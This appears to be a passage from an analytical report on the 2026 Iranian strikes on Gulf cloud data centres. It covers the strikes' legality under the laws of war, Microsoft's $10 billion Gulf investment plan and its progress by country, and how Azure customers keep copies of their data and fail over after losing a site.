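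The UAE strikes are unlikely to have been accidental, because the same wave of attacks hit two AWS buildings in zones that the company keeps physically apart. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit them, because Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a big target. The evidence of intent is much weaker for Bahrain in March, despite what Fars said, because the damage there came from a near miss.

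The military explanation has some basis. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including the AI model Claude, which it has used for intelligence work. But US rules require cloud providers to keep government and military data inside the United States or on Defense Department bases unless they have special authorisation. Researchers at the journal Just Security, cited by Georgia Tech, knew of no such authorisation for Amazon's Gulf sites. RUSI also considers it very unlikely that Iran knew what was running in these particular buildings. Whether they ran military work would bear on whether the strikes were lawful, but it probably didn't decide whether Iran launched them.

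Iran's stated reasons also kept changing. On 2 April the IRGC said it had attacked Amazon in Bahrain in retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians, and called this its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms in the region, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Fars's account of a deliberate attack a month earlier, unless the IRGC meant only the first action in a new round. In July Iran's stated reason was a US attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. The Bahrain region had been out of service for months by then, so the IRGC can hardly have expected to interrupt anything important there.

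The later strikes, at least, seem intended more to punish than to disrupt the US military. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to harm Gulf states that had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, by damaging their reputation as safe places to invest. It may also have wanted ordinary people to feel the war when their bank or taxi app stopped working, RUSI suggests. Georgia Tech raises the simpler possibility that data centres were targets of convenience. They are big and fragile, have no air defences of their own, and made up only a small share of the civilian sites that Iran hit.

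None of these motives depends much on what Amazon's customers were doing. They would apply about as well to any large American cloud company in the Gulf.

### The target list and Microsoft

Around 11 March, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the IRGC, published a list of about 30 sites in the Middle East that it called "enemy technology infrastructure" and Iran's "new targets". *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (Desmarais, 2026) identifies the companies on the list as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. Many of the sites were in Dubai and Tel Aviv. The list included data centres and offices, including a Microsoft office in Tel Aviv.

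The list appeared around the time a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data centre belonging to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. Morales links Iran's threat to an attack on a Tehran bank that reportedly killed several employees. The Iranian authorities may therefore have seen their list as retaliation in kind, although they had struck Amazon first.

A more direct threat followed on 31 March, when the IRGC named 18 American companies, again including Microsoft, and told their employees to "immediately leave their workplaces to preserve their lives", according to Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. The strike on Batelco's headquarters came the next day. On 2 April the IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government promptly denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle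 data center in Dubai*, but Morales later reported the strike as fact.

The threats were thus serious, but the IRGC's claims of success are not reliable evidence of what it hit. In early March Fars claimed that "targeted attacks" on both Amazon and Microsoft had dealt the enemy a "heavy blow", but heise online found no reports of disruption at Microsoft, and all Azure services in the Middle East were working at the time.

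As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed strike on a Microsoft data centre in the Gulf. A serious strike would have been hard to hide. When drones hit Amazon's data centres, companies that depended on them were posting public notices within two hours, and banking services and apps visibly went down. A near miss, or damage to a building that held no customer's live systems, could more easily have gone unreported.

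Microsoft's better record so far is weak evidence that its sites are safer. Public accounts of the attacks give no sign that Iran tried to hit an Azure region and failed, or that Microsoft's buildings had protection that Amazon's lacked. Iran may have chosen to strike other sites, and Microsoft was still on its list of targets.

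## What Microsoft did and said from March to August 2026

Microsoft's Gulf regions stayed in service while Amazon was trying to recover data from burnt buildings. Microsoft said little publicly about the war, though Smith later described some early help for customers. In an April interview, he also talked about building data centres differently in dangerous places and protecting them through international law.

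### Help for customers and staff

In the September interview carried by Geo News, Smith told Reuters that Microsoft supported local partners during the conflict and was carrying out digital resilience assessments even in the first week. That week, 28 February to 6 March, included the first drone strikes on Amazon.

A resilience assessment reviews which systems and data a customer cannot do without and how they would survive a loss. For the invented bank, the reviewers might start by ranking its services, with payments near the top and the staff canteen's ordering system near the bottom. They would then trace everything payments depend on, including suppliers' software in other companies' clouds. This step matters, as First Abu Dhabi Bank found when it suffered in Amazon's outage despite having chosen Azure for its data centre. For each item, the reviewers ask where the copies are, how old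 they are, whether the law lets them leave the country and how long a restart would take.

An assessment in the first week could have been very valuable. MongoDB's customers in Bahrain had a little over three weeks before they could no longer move their databases, so a bank that found a gap in early March still had time to fix it. But moving data after an assessment takes additional time. Ukraine needed ten weeks to transfer its most important systems, even after its parliament had changed the law.

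The evidence for this help is thin. Smith described it almost seven months later, while promoting a plan with resilience as a main theme, and "local partners" could mean anything from ministries to firms that resell Azure. No Gulf government or customer seems to have publicly described an assessment. Microsoft said much more about its work in Ukraine, where it counted the ministries it had helped within four months. In an interview with GeekWire, Smith later put the company's aid to Ukraine at $239 million, including the $107 million for the move to the cloud.

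Secrecy is a plausible reason for the difference. A published list of ministries that rely on Microsoft would help Iran choose targets, and a bank has little to gain from telling its depositors that it had no backup abroad. The programme may also have been small. Customers probably did want this kind of help, since the market research firm IDC wrote in *Digital Fortresses in the Desert* (July 2026) that the war had forced companies to rethink their cloud strategy "from the ground up". That is evidence of demand across the region, but it doesn't show how much of it Microsoft met.

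Five of the roughly 30 sites on Tasnim's March target list belonged to Microsoft. A 24 March column on longform.social describes them as cloud and data-centre infrastructure in Israel, the UAE and Bahrain, and offices in Israel and the UAE. It is odd that the list includes a Microsoft site in Bahrain, where the company has no cloud region, but none in Qatar, where it has one. Microsoft may have had smaller equipment in Bahrain, or whoever compiled the list may have known only roughly where its data centres were.

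On 31 March, the IRGC told employees of 18 American companies to leave their workplaces. Microsoft had to weigh its employees' safety against keeping its regions running. Engineers can manage most of a cloud remotely, but staff on site have to replace failed disks and refuel generators. Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly whether it evacuated staff, closed offices or added protection to its sites.

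### Smith's April interview

In early April Smith said the attacks would have "some influence over time" on how companies design and build data centres, and that the changes might differ from place to place. The Register reported the remarks, and Briefly summarised them in *Microsoft hints at bit bunkers for war zones*. Smith also called for strong international rules to protect civilian infrastructure, including data centres.

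The headline overstates what Smith said. He doesn't mention bunkers or armour in any of the quoted remarks, and "some influence over time" commits Microsoft to very little. Any new design would also come too late for the buildings Microsoft had already finished in the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which it could only retrofit with protection.

There was good reason to consider new designs anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Winter-Levy, the Carnegie analyst, expected physical attacks on data centres to become more common, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. James Shires of the British think tank Virtual Routes told Euronews (2026) that hyperscalers such as Microsoft were probably most at risk if an attacker wanted to show how vulnerable these systems are.

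### What physical protection can do

One option is dispersal, which means spreading the same capacity over more and smaller sites. Suppose an attacker launches ten drones, and each has a 20% chance of getting through and disabling the site it is aimed at. If all the capacity is at one site, the chance that at least one drone gets through is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

so the provider has an 89% chance of losing everything. If the capacity is spread over ten sites and each draws one drone, the provider loses 20% of it on average, and the chance of losing all ten is about one in 10 million. The example flatters dispersal, because one drone would rarely stop a large campus with several buildings. But it shows why an attacker would prefer a single big target.

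The flyingpenguin security blog post *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones* points out that zones tens of kilometres apart are all within range of the same attacker. Ten small sites around Abu Dhabi would force Iran to use more drones, but Iran could still reach all of them, and a determined attacker has more drones to send.

Dispersal also costs more, since every site needs its own grid connection, generators and guards. Dispersal suits a bank's payment system better than AI, because the thousands of chips that train a large model constantly exchange data, which works best when they are close together. For this reason, the industry has been concentrating its chips. Stargate UAE, a campus planned for Abu Dhabi, would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, according to Fortune.

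A provider can instead harden the building with thick concrete or put it underground. Companies already run data centres in old mines and bunkers in Europe and the United States. Heat is the main difficulty, because almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat that has to leave the building. Take a site of 200 megawatts, as much capacity as Khazna is adding for Microsoft in the UAE. A cubic metre of hot Gulf air absorbs about 1.1 kilojoules for each degree it warms. If the air warms by 15 degrees on its way through the cooling equipment, the site needs

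200,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.1 × 15) ≈ 12,000 cubic metres of air per second.

At 5 metres per second, that takes about 2,400 square metres of openings, roughly a third of a football pitch. Seawater or evaporative cooling would reduce that area, but those systems need pumps, pipes and towers that a drone can also hit, so a buried server hall still has a large, vulnerable part at the surface.

The power and cooling equipment can be partly protected too. This would help keep the service running, whereas concrete around the server hall mainly protects data. Ukraine has surrounded many of its electrical transformers with stone-filled cages against fragments, and has built concrete shelters over some of them against drones. A data centre could do the same for its transformers and generators, and spread out its chillers so that one hit doesn't stop them all. Stronger fire walls between server halls might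 be the best value, because fire and firefighting water did much of the damage at Amazon's sites.

Microsoft has not published a cost for any of this, but an invented example shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a site and its machines are worth $1 billion and will be in use for 15 years. Hardening adds $100 million and would prevent 70% of the loss from a hit that would otherwise destroy the site. If p is the chance of such a hit each year, hardening pays for itself when

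15 × p × 0.7 × $1 billion > $100 million,

which means p has to be above roughly 1%. Few companies would expect that level of risk in Ireland, but it's easy to believe in the Gulf in 2026. This would explain why Smith expected designs to vary from place to place. The sum leaves out what customers lose when a site burns, which makes hardening look better. It also ignores the possibility that Iran would simply attack a softer building next door.

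Unlike these measures, air defence can stop a drone before it hits, but in practice only states can provide it. The attacker has the cost advantage, because a Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, while Iran's Shahed drones are commonly estimated to cost about $20,000 to $50,000 each. Cheaper guns and interceptor drones help, but a government still has to choose what to defend, and data centres compete for protection with airports, power stations and the desalination plants that supply drinking water. OODA Loop's *Iran hits Amazon data centres in jolt to Gulf AI drive*, a brief on a Financial Times report, describes cloud sites as hard to defend against air attack. Placing an air-defence battery right next to a data centre also puts a lawful military target beside it.

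### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Smith also proposed stronger international rules. The rules already protect civilian buildings, so the dispute is mostly about when a data centre no longer counts as civilian.

The main text is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified it, but lawyers widely regard its basic rules on targeting as customary law that binds every state. Under the protocol, a building becomes a military objective only if it meets both of these conditions:

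- It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

If there is doubt about a normally civilian building, the protocol tells the attacker to presume that it is still civilian.

The laws of war have no special category for buildings with both civilian and military users. *Clouds of war*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), accepts that a data centre serving both may be a legitimate target. Whether it is one depends heavily on the details, as a few hypothetical cases show.

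| What the data centre runs | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| Banks, shops and hospitals only | No |
| An army's recruitment website as well | Probably not, because it contributes little to military action |
| Targeting software for forces in the war, with no copy elsewhere | Probably |
| The same software, with a copy elsewhere that takes over in minutes | Doubtful, because destroying the building may bring little advantage |

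If failover lets a military program restart in another country, bombing one building achieves little and is harder to justify legally. But an attacker might respond by attacking every site that could run the program. UNIDIR warns that a state could feel compelled to hit infrastructure well outside the war zone to deny its enemy the cloud, which would spread the conflict.

Even if the building is a military objective, attacking it is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This proportionality test has no formula, and it depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how things turned out. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the building is used for and choosing the method that harms civilians least.

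It isn't clear how to count the civilian harm from a cloud outage. Deaths and injuries in the building count, and so do burnt servers that belong to civilians. If a hospital loses its records and patients die, most lawyers would probably count that too, provided the attacker could have foreseen it. A day without a taxi app would count for little or nothing. The status of the data itself is disputed. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not consider data a legal "object". On that view, the permanent loss of customers' records in Bahrain might count for little beyond its consequences and the price of the disks.

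### Iran's argument and the reply

Iranian state media argued that the strikes were justified because the data centres may support US military and intelligence operations, according to Briefly. The argument is sound in principle. *Cloud to ground*, published in The Strategist by an Australian defence think tank, describes how data centres now run AI-assisted targeting and intelligence systems alongside government identity systems and banking. The Washington Post reported that Claude was part of a system that helped US forces select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this war. Iran would have a strong case that a building such a system relied on was a military objective.

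Some American critics of the war also partly blame Washington. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the US government treated investment in Gulf data centres as a test of loyalty, then made the centres dual-use for its own military. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint.

The best reply is that "may support" is not enough. The legal test applies to the particular building, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a military objective. US rules normally require military data to be kept in the United States or on defence bases, so Iran needed some reason to think that these Gulf sites were exceptions, and it has not published one.

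Iran's later statements weaken its case further. In April the IRGC gave retaliation for assassinations as its reason, but retaliation is not a military advantage gained from disabling a data centre. The IRGC also threatened whole companies, whose employees are almost all civilians. Warning them to leave work was better than giving no warning, but a civilian office does not become a lawful target if people stay.

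A separate body of law governs whether Iran could use force on UAE or Bahraini territory at all. Even if Iran were right that hosting US attacks makes a state a legitimate target, its forces would still have to limit their attacks there to military objectives.

The United States and Israel are poorly placed to insist on a strict reading. NDTV reported that a missile, apparently fired by one of them, hit Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran on 11 March. The bank has long had ties to Iran's armed forces, so the strike arguably disrupted military pay, but paying soldiers contributes only fairly indirectly to military action. The United States has traditionally taken a broader view than most states and accepted some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort. If that reasoning covers an Iranian bank, Iran could apply it to a cloud that hosts banks in a country helping its enemies. In RUSI's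 *Times Radio Tech Report* (2026), the think tank's commentator said that data centres "can very much be legitimate military targets" and noted that the United States had targeted some in Iran.

### Armed forces on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft has shared a large Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Google and Oracle since December 2022, but there seems to be no public evidence that US forces ran anything for this war in Microsoft's Gulf regions.

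More is known about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, though in a different war, the one on Gaza. Microsoft opened an internal review in 2025 over allegations that Israel's defence ministry was using Azure for mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry into Israel’s use* (Arab News, 2026). It completed the review in June 2026. *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the finding that Israel had used Microsoft's cloud and AI services in the war. Microsoft promised closer human rights oversight of national security agencies that use its products.

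The Guardian reported in 2025 that much of the Israeli military's data was in Microsoft data centres in the Netherlands. Military work on a commercial cloud can therefore run thousands of kilometres from the fighting, and a data centre's location in the Gulf is weak evidence of whether any army uses it. If Israeli forces also used Microsoft's data centres in Israel for operations against Iran, those buildings would be much more likely to be lawful targets than the ones in Dubai or Doha.

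This complicates Smith's call for better rules. Hospitals have special protection in war, but they can lose it if someone uses them to harm the enemy. A similar rule for data centres would need some way to show that a building hosts no military work, and outsiders can't easily inspect a cloud whose customers encrypt their data. Microsoft could partly solve this on its own by keeping armed forces out of its Gulf cloud regions and saying so publicly. It does not appear to have made such a promise, which would exclude Gulf armies as well as American forces. Gulf armies have spent much of 2026 shooting down Iranian missiles and drones. If one of them moved its air-defence software onto Azure, the building that holds its country's bank records could become a military objective.

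## The September 2026 plan: old money, new money and progress by country

Microsoft's September plan covers more than $10 billion of capital and operating expenditure through 2030, according to TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026). Well over half of that money is probably part of the programme Microsoft had already announced for the UAE, although Smith presented the plan as the old commitments plus new ones.

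### What is in the plan

Smith told Reuters, in an interview carried by Geo News, that the sum reflects both an "ongoing build-out of infrastructure" and an expansion of operations. In Microsoft's pre-war plan for the UAE, capital expenditure made up about 70% of the spending for 2026 to 2029. If the four-country plan has a similar split, about $7 billion will go on lasting assets and $3 billion on running costs. Some of those running costs are for keeping the existing UAE and Qatar regions open, not for expansion.

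Alongside the main sum, Microsoft promised more than $400 million for cables, a digital resilience initiative and more cyber-defence work with Gulf governments. It also pledged to replenish more water than its Middle East operations use, to favour cooling that consumes no water and to work with utilities on buying more carbon-free electricity, according to ServerNews' *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (2026).

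The plan is large for the region but modest for the industry. Warner called it "a drop in the bucket" compared with global AI spending. ServerNews noted that in April Microsoft had promised $10 billion for AI infrastructure in Japan, so the four Gulf states together are getting roughly as much as Japan alone.

Microsoft also aims to teach AI skills to more than 4.2 million people by 2030. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News, in *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设* (2026), described this as the continuation of an existing plan, and two earlier pledges already total four million people. Before the war, Microsoft (2025) had committed to training one million people in the UAE, with a deadline of 2027 according to its *Accelerating together* (2025). On 1 September 2026, three weeks before the announcement, the Microsoft executive Zainab Al-Amin told the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026)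 that the company was committed to training three million Saudis by 2030. If the new target covers only the four countries in the plan, these pledges leave about 200,000 people for Qatar and Kuwait.

Much of the Saudi training has already happened. Al-Amin said Microsoft had taught the basics of AI to about 1.6 million people since April. That is more than 300,000 a month, roughly the total Microsoft said it had reached in Saudi Arabia by October 2025. At that speed, most of the courses must be short. They may well help a teacher or civil servant use Copilot, but restoring a bank's payment system after a strike takes experienced engineers, and the training figures don't show how many of them the region will gain.

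### Humain and Qai

Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and took a seat on its board. It plans no capital investment in the national AI companies of Saudi Arabia and Qatar, Humain and Qai. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft will instead work with them "in selected areas that are priorities for them".

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. On 26 August, four weeks before the Gulf plan, Humain (2026) announced a long-term collaboration with Microsoft. Humain plans to offer ALLaM, its family of Arabic language models, through Copilot and through Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building applications on AI models. Joint teams of engineers will help other organisations build and run such applications. Al-Amin told Al-Eqtisadiah that Microsoft will also supply its own services to Humain, and that the two companies'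 engineers will develop new models together.

The deal as described mainly covers software and sales, and doesn't seem to require a new Microsoft building in Saudi Arabia. Microsoft can earn money from Humain's models and customers without owning part of a company whose chips may also end up within Iran's range. In return, it gives up some influence, since it will have no board seat and Humain can still work with Microsoft's rivals. Amazon separately plans an AI zone with Humain, according to Ifynx.

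The deal may make ALLaM harder to destroy. Al-Amin said offering it on Microsoft's platforms would help it reach markets around the world, and if Microsoft runs copies in data centres outside the Gulf, the model would survive the loss of every site in the region. Those copies wouldn't protect the records of Saudi companies that use ALLaM, which would need to be copied separately.

Smith named no projects for Qai, so it isn't clear what the Qatari partnership involves, and he mentioned no Kuwaiti company of this kind.

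### How much of the $10 billion is new

To test Smith's claim that Microsoft is keeping its pre-war investments and adding to them, one would subtract the pre-war plans from the new total. But only the UAE part of those plans is public. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would spend over $7.9 billion there from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029. When Smith announced the new plan, about 3.27 of those four years remained. If Microsoft was spending at a steady rate, it still had

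$7.9 billion × 3.27 ÷ 4 ≈ $6.5 billion

left to spend in the UAE. Smith's total runs from September 2026 and includes the ongoing build-out, so this $6.5 billion should be part of the $10 billion. That leaves about $3.5 billion for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, and for the UAE in 2030. The remainder could be somewhat bigger, because Microsoft promised "more than" $10 billion.

This remainder depends heavily on whether the new plan includes UAE spending in 2030. The pre-war plan ran to the end of 2029, and another year at the same pace would cost about $2 billion, leaving only $1.5 billion for the other three countries. TradeArabia wrote that the spending runs through 2030, while Jiemian News wrote that it comes before 2030.

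Steady spending is also an assumption. Microsoft may have spent heavily early in 2026 to get new capacity running, or the war may have delayed construction. The last two rows below show how much this matters, using invented cases in which running costs stay steady and only the timing of capital expenditure changes.

| UAE spending from January to September 2026 | Left of the UAE plan | Left for everything else | Left for the other three countries if the UAE needs $2 billion in 2030 |
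|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $6.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Half of the four years' capital expenditure already made | $4.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| No capital expenditure made yet | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait might therefore share anything from $0.5 billion to $5.3 billion. Amazon planned to invest more than $5.3 billion in its Saudi region alone, according to Ifynx. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Amazon's presumably includes construction and Microsoft has already finished its Saudi buildings. Still, the plan probably doesn't include enough money for a very large new AI campus in any of these three countries, unless a partner pays for most of it.

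The new share is smaller than the remainder, because Microsoft already had plans for these countries before the war. It was going to open the Saudi region, which needs servers, power and staff. It also planned to set up a region in Kuwait and keep running the one in Qatar. It did not publish a full budget for any of this. When it announced the Saudi opening date in February, for example, it gave the quarter and the number of zones but no spending figure.

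In the steady-spending case, the September plan adds nothing if Microsoft had budgeted $3.5 billion for these three countries before the war. If it had budgeted $1 billion, the plan adds $2.5 billion, though up to $2 billion of this could be the extra year in the UAE. That extra year would be new money in a sense, but it would continue spending at the old pace rather than accelerate it. Nobody outside the company can work out where the pre-war budget fell between these two figures.

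The annual averages are also inconclusive. Spread to the end of 2030, $10 billion is about $2.3 billion a year for four countries, and Microsoft had planned nearly $2 billion a year for the UAE alone. If Microsoft spends it all by the end of 2029, the average rises to about $3.1 billion. Smith called it "an aggressive spending schedule", and Warner wrote that Microsoft was accelerating its investment. Both descriptions could be right, but the published figures are also consistent with Microsoft having merely added up its existing plans.

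The evidence better supports the claim that Microsoft kept those plans. The $10 billion is enough to cover the entire unspent part of the UAE programme. On 31 August, after six months of war, the company gave a November date for Saudi Arabia, which was within the quarter it had promised in February. Delays to particular projects may still not show up in a total for the next four years, and Microsoft could quietly spend less if the war goes badly.

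Smith said he could not break the money down by country or project, citing security among other factors. Security is a good reason not to publish a list of projects, because the IRGC could use it to find the most expensive targets, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold country totals. Microsoft had published the UAE's total only ten months earlier, split into capital and running costs, and knowing Kuwait's total would give an attacker little help in choosing targets. Country totals might be commercially awkward, though, if one government could see how much less it was getting than its neighbour.

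### Where the sites stand in December 2026

| Country | Cloud regions in operation | What Microsoft has promised next | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Dubai and Abu Dhabi | 200 megawatts of capacity, starting before the end of 2026 | No announcement that any of it is running |
| Saudi Arabia | None | A region in the Eastern Province in November 2026 | Still "coming soon" on 28 November |
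| Qatar | One, open since 2022 | No second region | No announced change |
| Kuwait | None | A region, with no date | Still a plan |

The Saudi region should have opened by now. Microsoft promised at LEAP, a Saudi technology conference, to open it in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026). The company did not give a day, list the services or name the first customers. Ifynx found that Microsoft had updated its public list of regions on 22 November and still marked the Saudi one as coming soon. Microsoft does not appear to have announced an opening since then.

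Ifynx cautioned that this doesn't prove a delay, since companies often change such pages on the day a region opens, and the February promise gives Microsoft until the end of December. In August, a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum wrote that the fourth quarter was a target, not a confirmed date. Even if the opening slips into 2027, the war would be only one possible reason. Before the fighting began, the gap between finished buildings and an open region was already going to be almost two years. Ifynx sensibly advises customers not to schedule anything that depends on the region until Microsoft says it is generally available.

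When it opens, the region will be in the Dammam area and, unlike Dubai and Abu Dhabi, will have no paired region to help it recover. A customer whose data must stay in Saudi Arabia will therefore have no other Microsoft region to fail over to. The customer could keep a copy with another provider, but Google's Saudi region is also in Dammam, so an attack on the area could affect both. Oracle has regions in Riyadh and in Jeddah, which is on the Red Sea about 1,200 kilometres from Dammam. Amazon plans to open a Saudi region in December.

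The next deadline in the UAE is for Khazna's 200-megawatt expansion, which is old money because it is part of the pre-war commitment. Nukta's *Microsoft boosts UAE footprint* reports that Amr Kamel, Microsoft's head in the UAE, spoke of adding the 200 megawatts by 2026. But according to LexisNexis' *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 MW data centre capacity expansion in the UAE*, the two companies' joint statement had promised only a first part by the end of the year. The joint statement is safer to rely on, because companies usually open sites of this size in stages. With less than four weeks left, Microsoft does not appear to have said that any of the capacity is in use.

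Kamel also said the expansion would improve security and resilience for government and private customers. It might, if Microsoft reserves some of the machines for customers who lose another site. But the companies have not published the expansion's location or layout, so outsiders can't tell whether one attack could disable both the new capacity and the systems it would back up.

Microsoft has an open region in Qatar but has not announced any specific project there with the new money. Some of it may go on more servers in the existing buildings, which would add capacity without giving customers a second location to move their work to. A second Qatari region would help with an ordinary fire or power failure, but the country is only about 160 kilometres long, so Iran could strike both.

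Kuwait has made the least visible progress. The Kuwaiti item on Microsoft's page of Middle East data-centre news is the original announcement of its "intent to establish" a region. ServerNews still described the region as a plan in September 2026, and Microsoft does not appear to have named a site or begun construction. Microsoft included Kuwait in the new programme, which suggests that it still means to go ahead despite the attacks on the country. If it starts building in 2027, most of the spending there will be recent, although Microsoft made the promise before the war.

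## How data and services are kept running when a site is lost

Microsoft's digital resilience initiative for the Gulf covers readiness, protection of critical data, continuity of government services, sovereign data and cyber-defence. Published accounts of it give little detail, so the tools Microsoft already sells are a better guide to how a ministry or bank would keep running after losing a site. Most of these tools help only if the customer has already chosen where to keep copies of its data, paid for them and practised switching over.

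### What Microsoft promised in September

Smith said in the interview carried by Geo News that Microsoft is working to help the Gulf countries with readiness and critical data, but he gave no targets. The assessments of early March seem to be the only specific readiness work he mentioned. Outsiders could check a promise that named a service and a time, for example that a health ministry can restart its prescription system within four hours and rehearses this twice a year.

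Microsoft made a stronger promise to governments. It said it would keep their services running without interruption and extend its commitments on sovereign data, according to ServerNews. No provider can guarantee uninterrupted service in a country where an attacker might destroy every data centre. Jiemian News described the initiative more modestly, as closer cooperation on data protection, business continuity and cybersecurity.

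Microsoft also plans to expand its cyber-defence work and give Gulf governments access to more expertise. A week after the announcement, Microsoft ranked the UAE among the top 12 targets for cyber threats and said the analysis would guide its cybersecurity collaboration there, according to *UAE among top 12 targets for cyber threats, says Microsoft* (Combs, 2026). The UAE is an obvious target because it is rich and at war, but its exact rank may not mean much because Microsoft sells security products and sees attacks mainly on its own customers.

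| Part of the initiative | What Microsoft said it would do | For whom | Known binding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Help them prepare | Gulf countries | None |
| Critical data | Help protect it | Gulf countries | None for the initiative itself |
| Continuity | Keep services running | Government bodies | None |
| Sovereign data | Extend existing commitments | Not specified | Existing contracts only |
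| Cyber-defence | Expand operations and share expertise | Gulf governments | None for the initiative itself |

Microsoft does not appear to have published any contract that makes these statements legally binding. In Europe, by contrast, its 2025 promise to fight shutdown orders was legally binding in government contracts by April 2026, according to Microsoft's *One year on*.

Australia's government took a looser approach in June 2026, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on digital resilience, covering secure cloud, cybersecurity, AI and critical infrastructure (Tarre, *Microsoft & Australia sign digital resilience deal*, 2026). Such a memorandum usually records what both sides intend and contains little that either could enforce in court. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Saudi Information Technology Company signed a similar memorandum with Microsoft in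 November 2025 to "explore" sovereign cloud services (Microsoft, 2025).

Microsoft has some binding duties in the Gulf, but they don't cover the loss of a site well. The public descriptions of its assurance agreement with G42, including the Abu Dhabi Media Office's, contain no obligation to restart a service after an attack. Azure's standard service-level agreement promises a certain percentage of uptime and a bill credit if Microsoft falls short, but it excludes failures caused by war. A Gulf government that wants more than a credit would have to negotiate for it, perhaps asking for reserved machines in a distant region and a recovery time that both sides test.

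### Where Azure keeps the copies

Microsoft's Azure documentation describes four main ways to store files. The customer chooses between them when it sets up its storage.

| Azure's name | Where the copies are | What they should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Locally redundant | Three copies in one data centre | A failed disk or rack of servers |
| Zone-redundant | Copies in three zones of one region | The loss of one zone |
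| Geo-redundant | Three copies in one data centre and three in the paired region | The loss of the home region, except for the latest changes |
| Geo-zone-redundant | Copies in three zones and three more in the paired region | The loss of one zone with no need to move, or of the whole home region except for the latest changes |

A paired region is the partner that Microsoft has assigned to a region for recovery. Geo-redundant storage keeps a copy of the data there. The copy is usually less than 15 minutes behind the original, but Microsoft doesn't guarantee this for the standard service. This storage costs roughly twice as much as the cheapest kind, and the customer also pays for sending the data.

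These options differ a lot across the Gulf.

| Region | Zones | Paired region |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Three | Abu Dhabi |
| Abu Dhabi | None listed | Dubai |
| Qatar | Three | None |
| Saudi Arabia East, not yet confirmed open | Three | None |
| Kuwait, planned | Not announced | Not announced |

Microsoft restricts access to its Abu Dhabi region, which is intended mainly for customers who need a second site inside the country. A company using the Dubai region therefore has to request access before it can run its own machines in Abu Dhabi. It should do so early, because if the Dubai region failed, a large share of its customers might try to move to Abu Dhabi within the same hour. Azure lets customers reserve machines in advance, but charges for them whether or not they are in use. Without a reservation, a customer whose data is safe in Abu Dhabi could still be unable to get a server there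 to run its services.

Azure's two geo-redundant options are not available in Qatar and Saudi Arabia, because there is no partner region to receive the copies. A customer in Doha who picks the safest available option gets copies in three zones, all in one small country. The customer can still send data to Europe with other tools. One copies files between storage accounts in any two regions, another keeps a second copy of a database, and a third, Azure Site Recovery, copies whole virtual machines. But the customer has to set these up separately for each service, and it is easy to forget one.

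The distant region also has to offer the same services as the home region. Microsoft (2026) said Saudi Arabia East would host "supported" services and "eligible" workloads, which suggests that some Azure products won't be there at first. A Saudi customer that builds on the local services should be able to move to a large European region fairly easily, but it may be harder for a European company to use Saudi Arabia as its backup.

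Customers also need backups, because if someone sabotages the data, replication carries the damage over to the distant copy. Azure Backup keeps older versions that customers can restore, and by default it holds a deleted backup for another 14 days in case an intruder deleted it. Customers can also lock backups so that even an administrator can't shorten how long Azure keeps them. The cyber-defence part of the initiative probably adds most to resilience here, because an intruder with an administrator's password could otherwise erase the distant copy without a physical attack.

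### Moving a whole service

With a copy in place, the customer still has to fail over. Suppose a ministry runs its permit system in Dubai and keeps a copy in Europe. After a strike on Dubai, the move would go roughly like this:

1. An official with the authority to do so decides that Dubai isn't coming back soon.
2. Engineers make the European database the main one, so that it accepts new entries.
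3. They start the machines that run the permit software, or enlarge a small set that was already running.
4. They point the ministry's web address at Europe.
5. Staff work out which recent entries never arrived.

Deciding whether to switch over can be harder than the engineering. Switching leaves behind any entries not yet copied to Europe, and if Dubai recovers an hour later, the ministry has to merge two sets of records that no longer match. If the ministry waits, its service stays down. The first public explanation for Amazon's outage on 1 March was a local power problem, so a sensible official could easily have decided to wait for the power to return.

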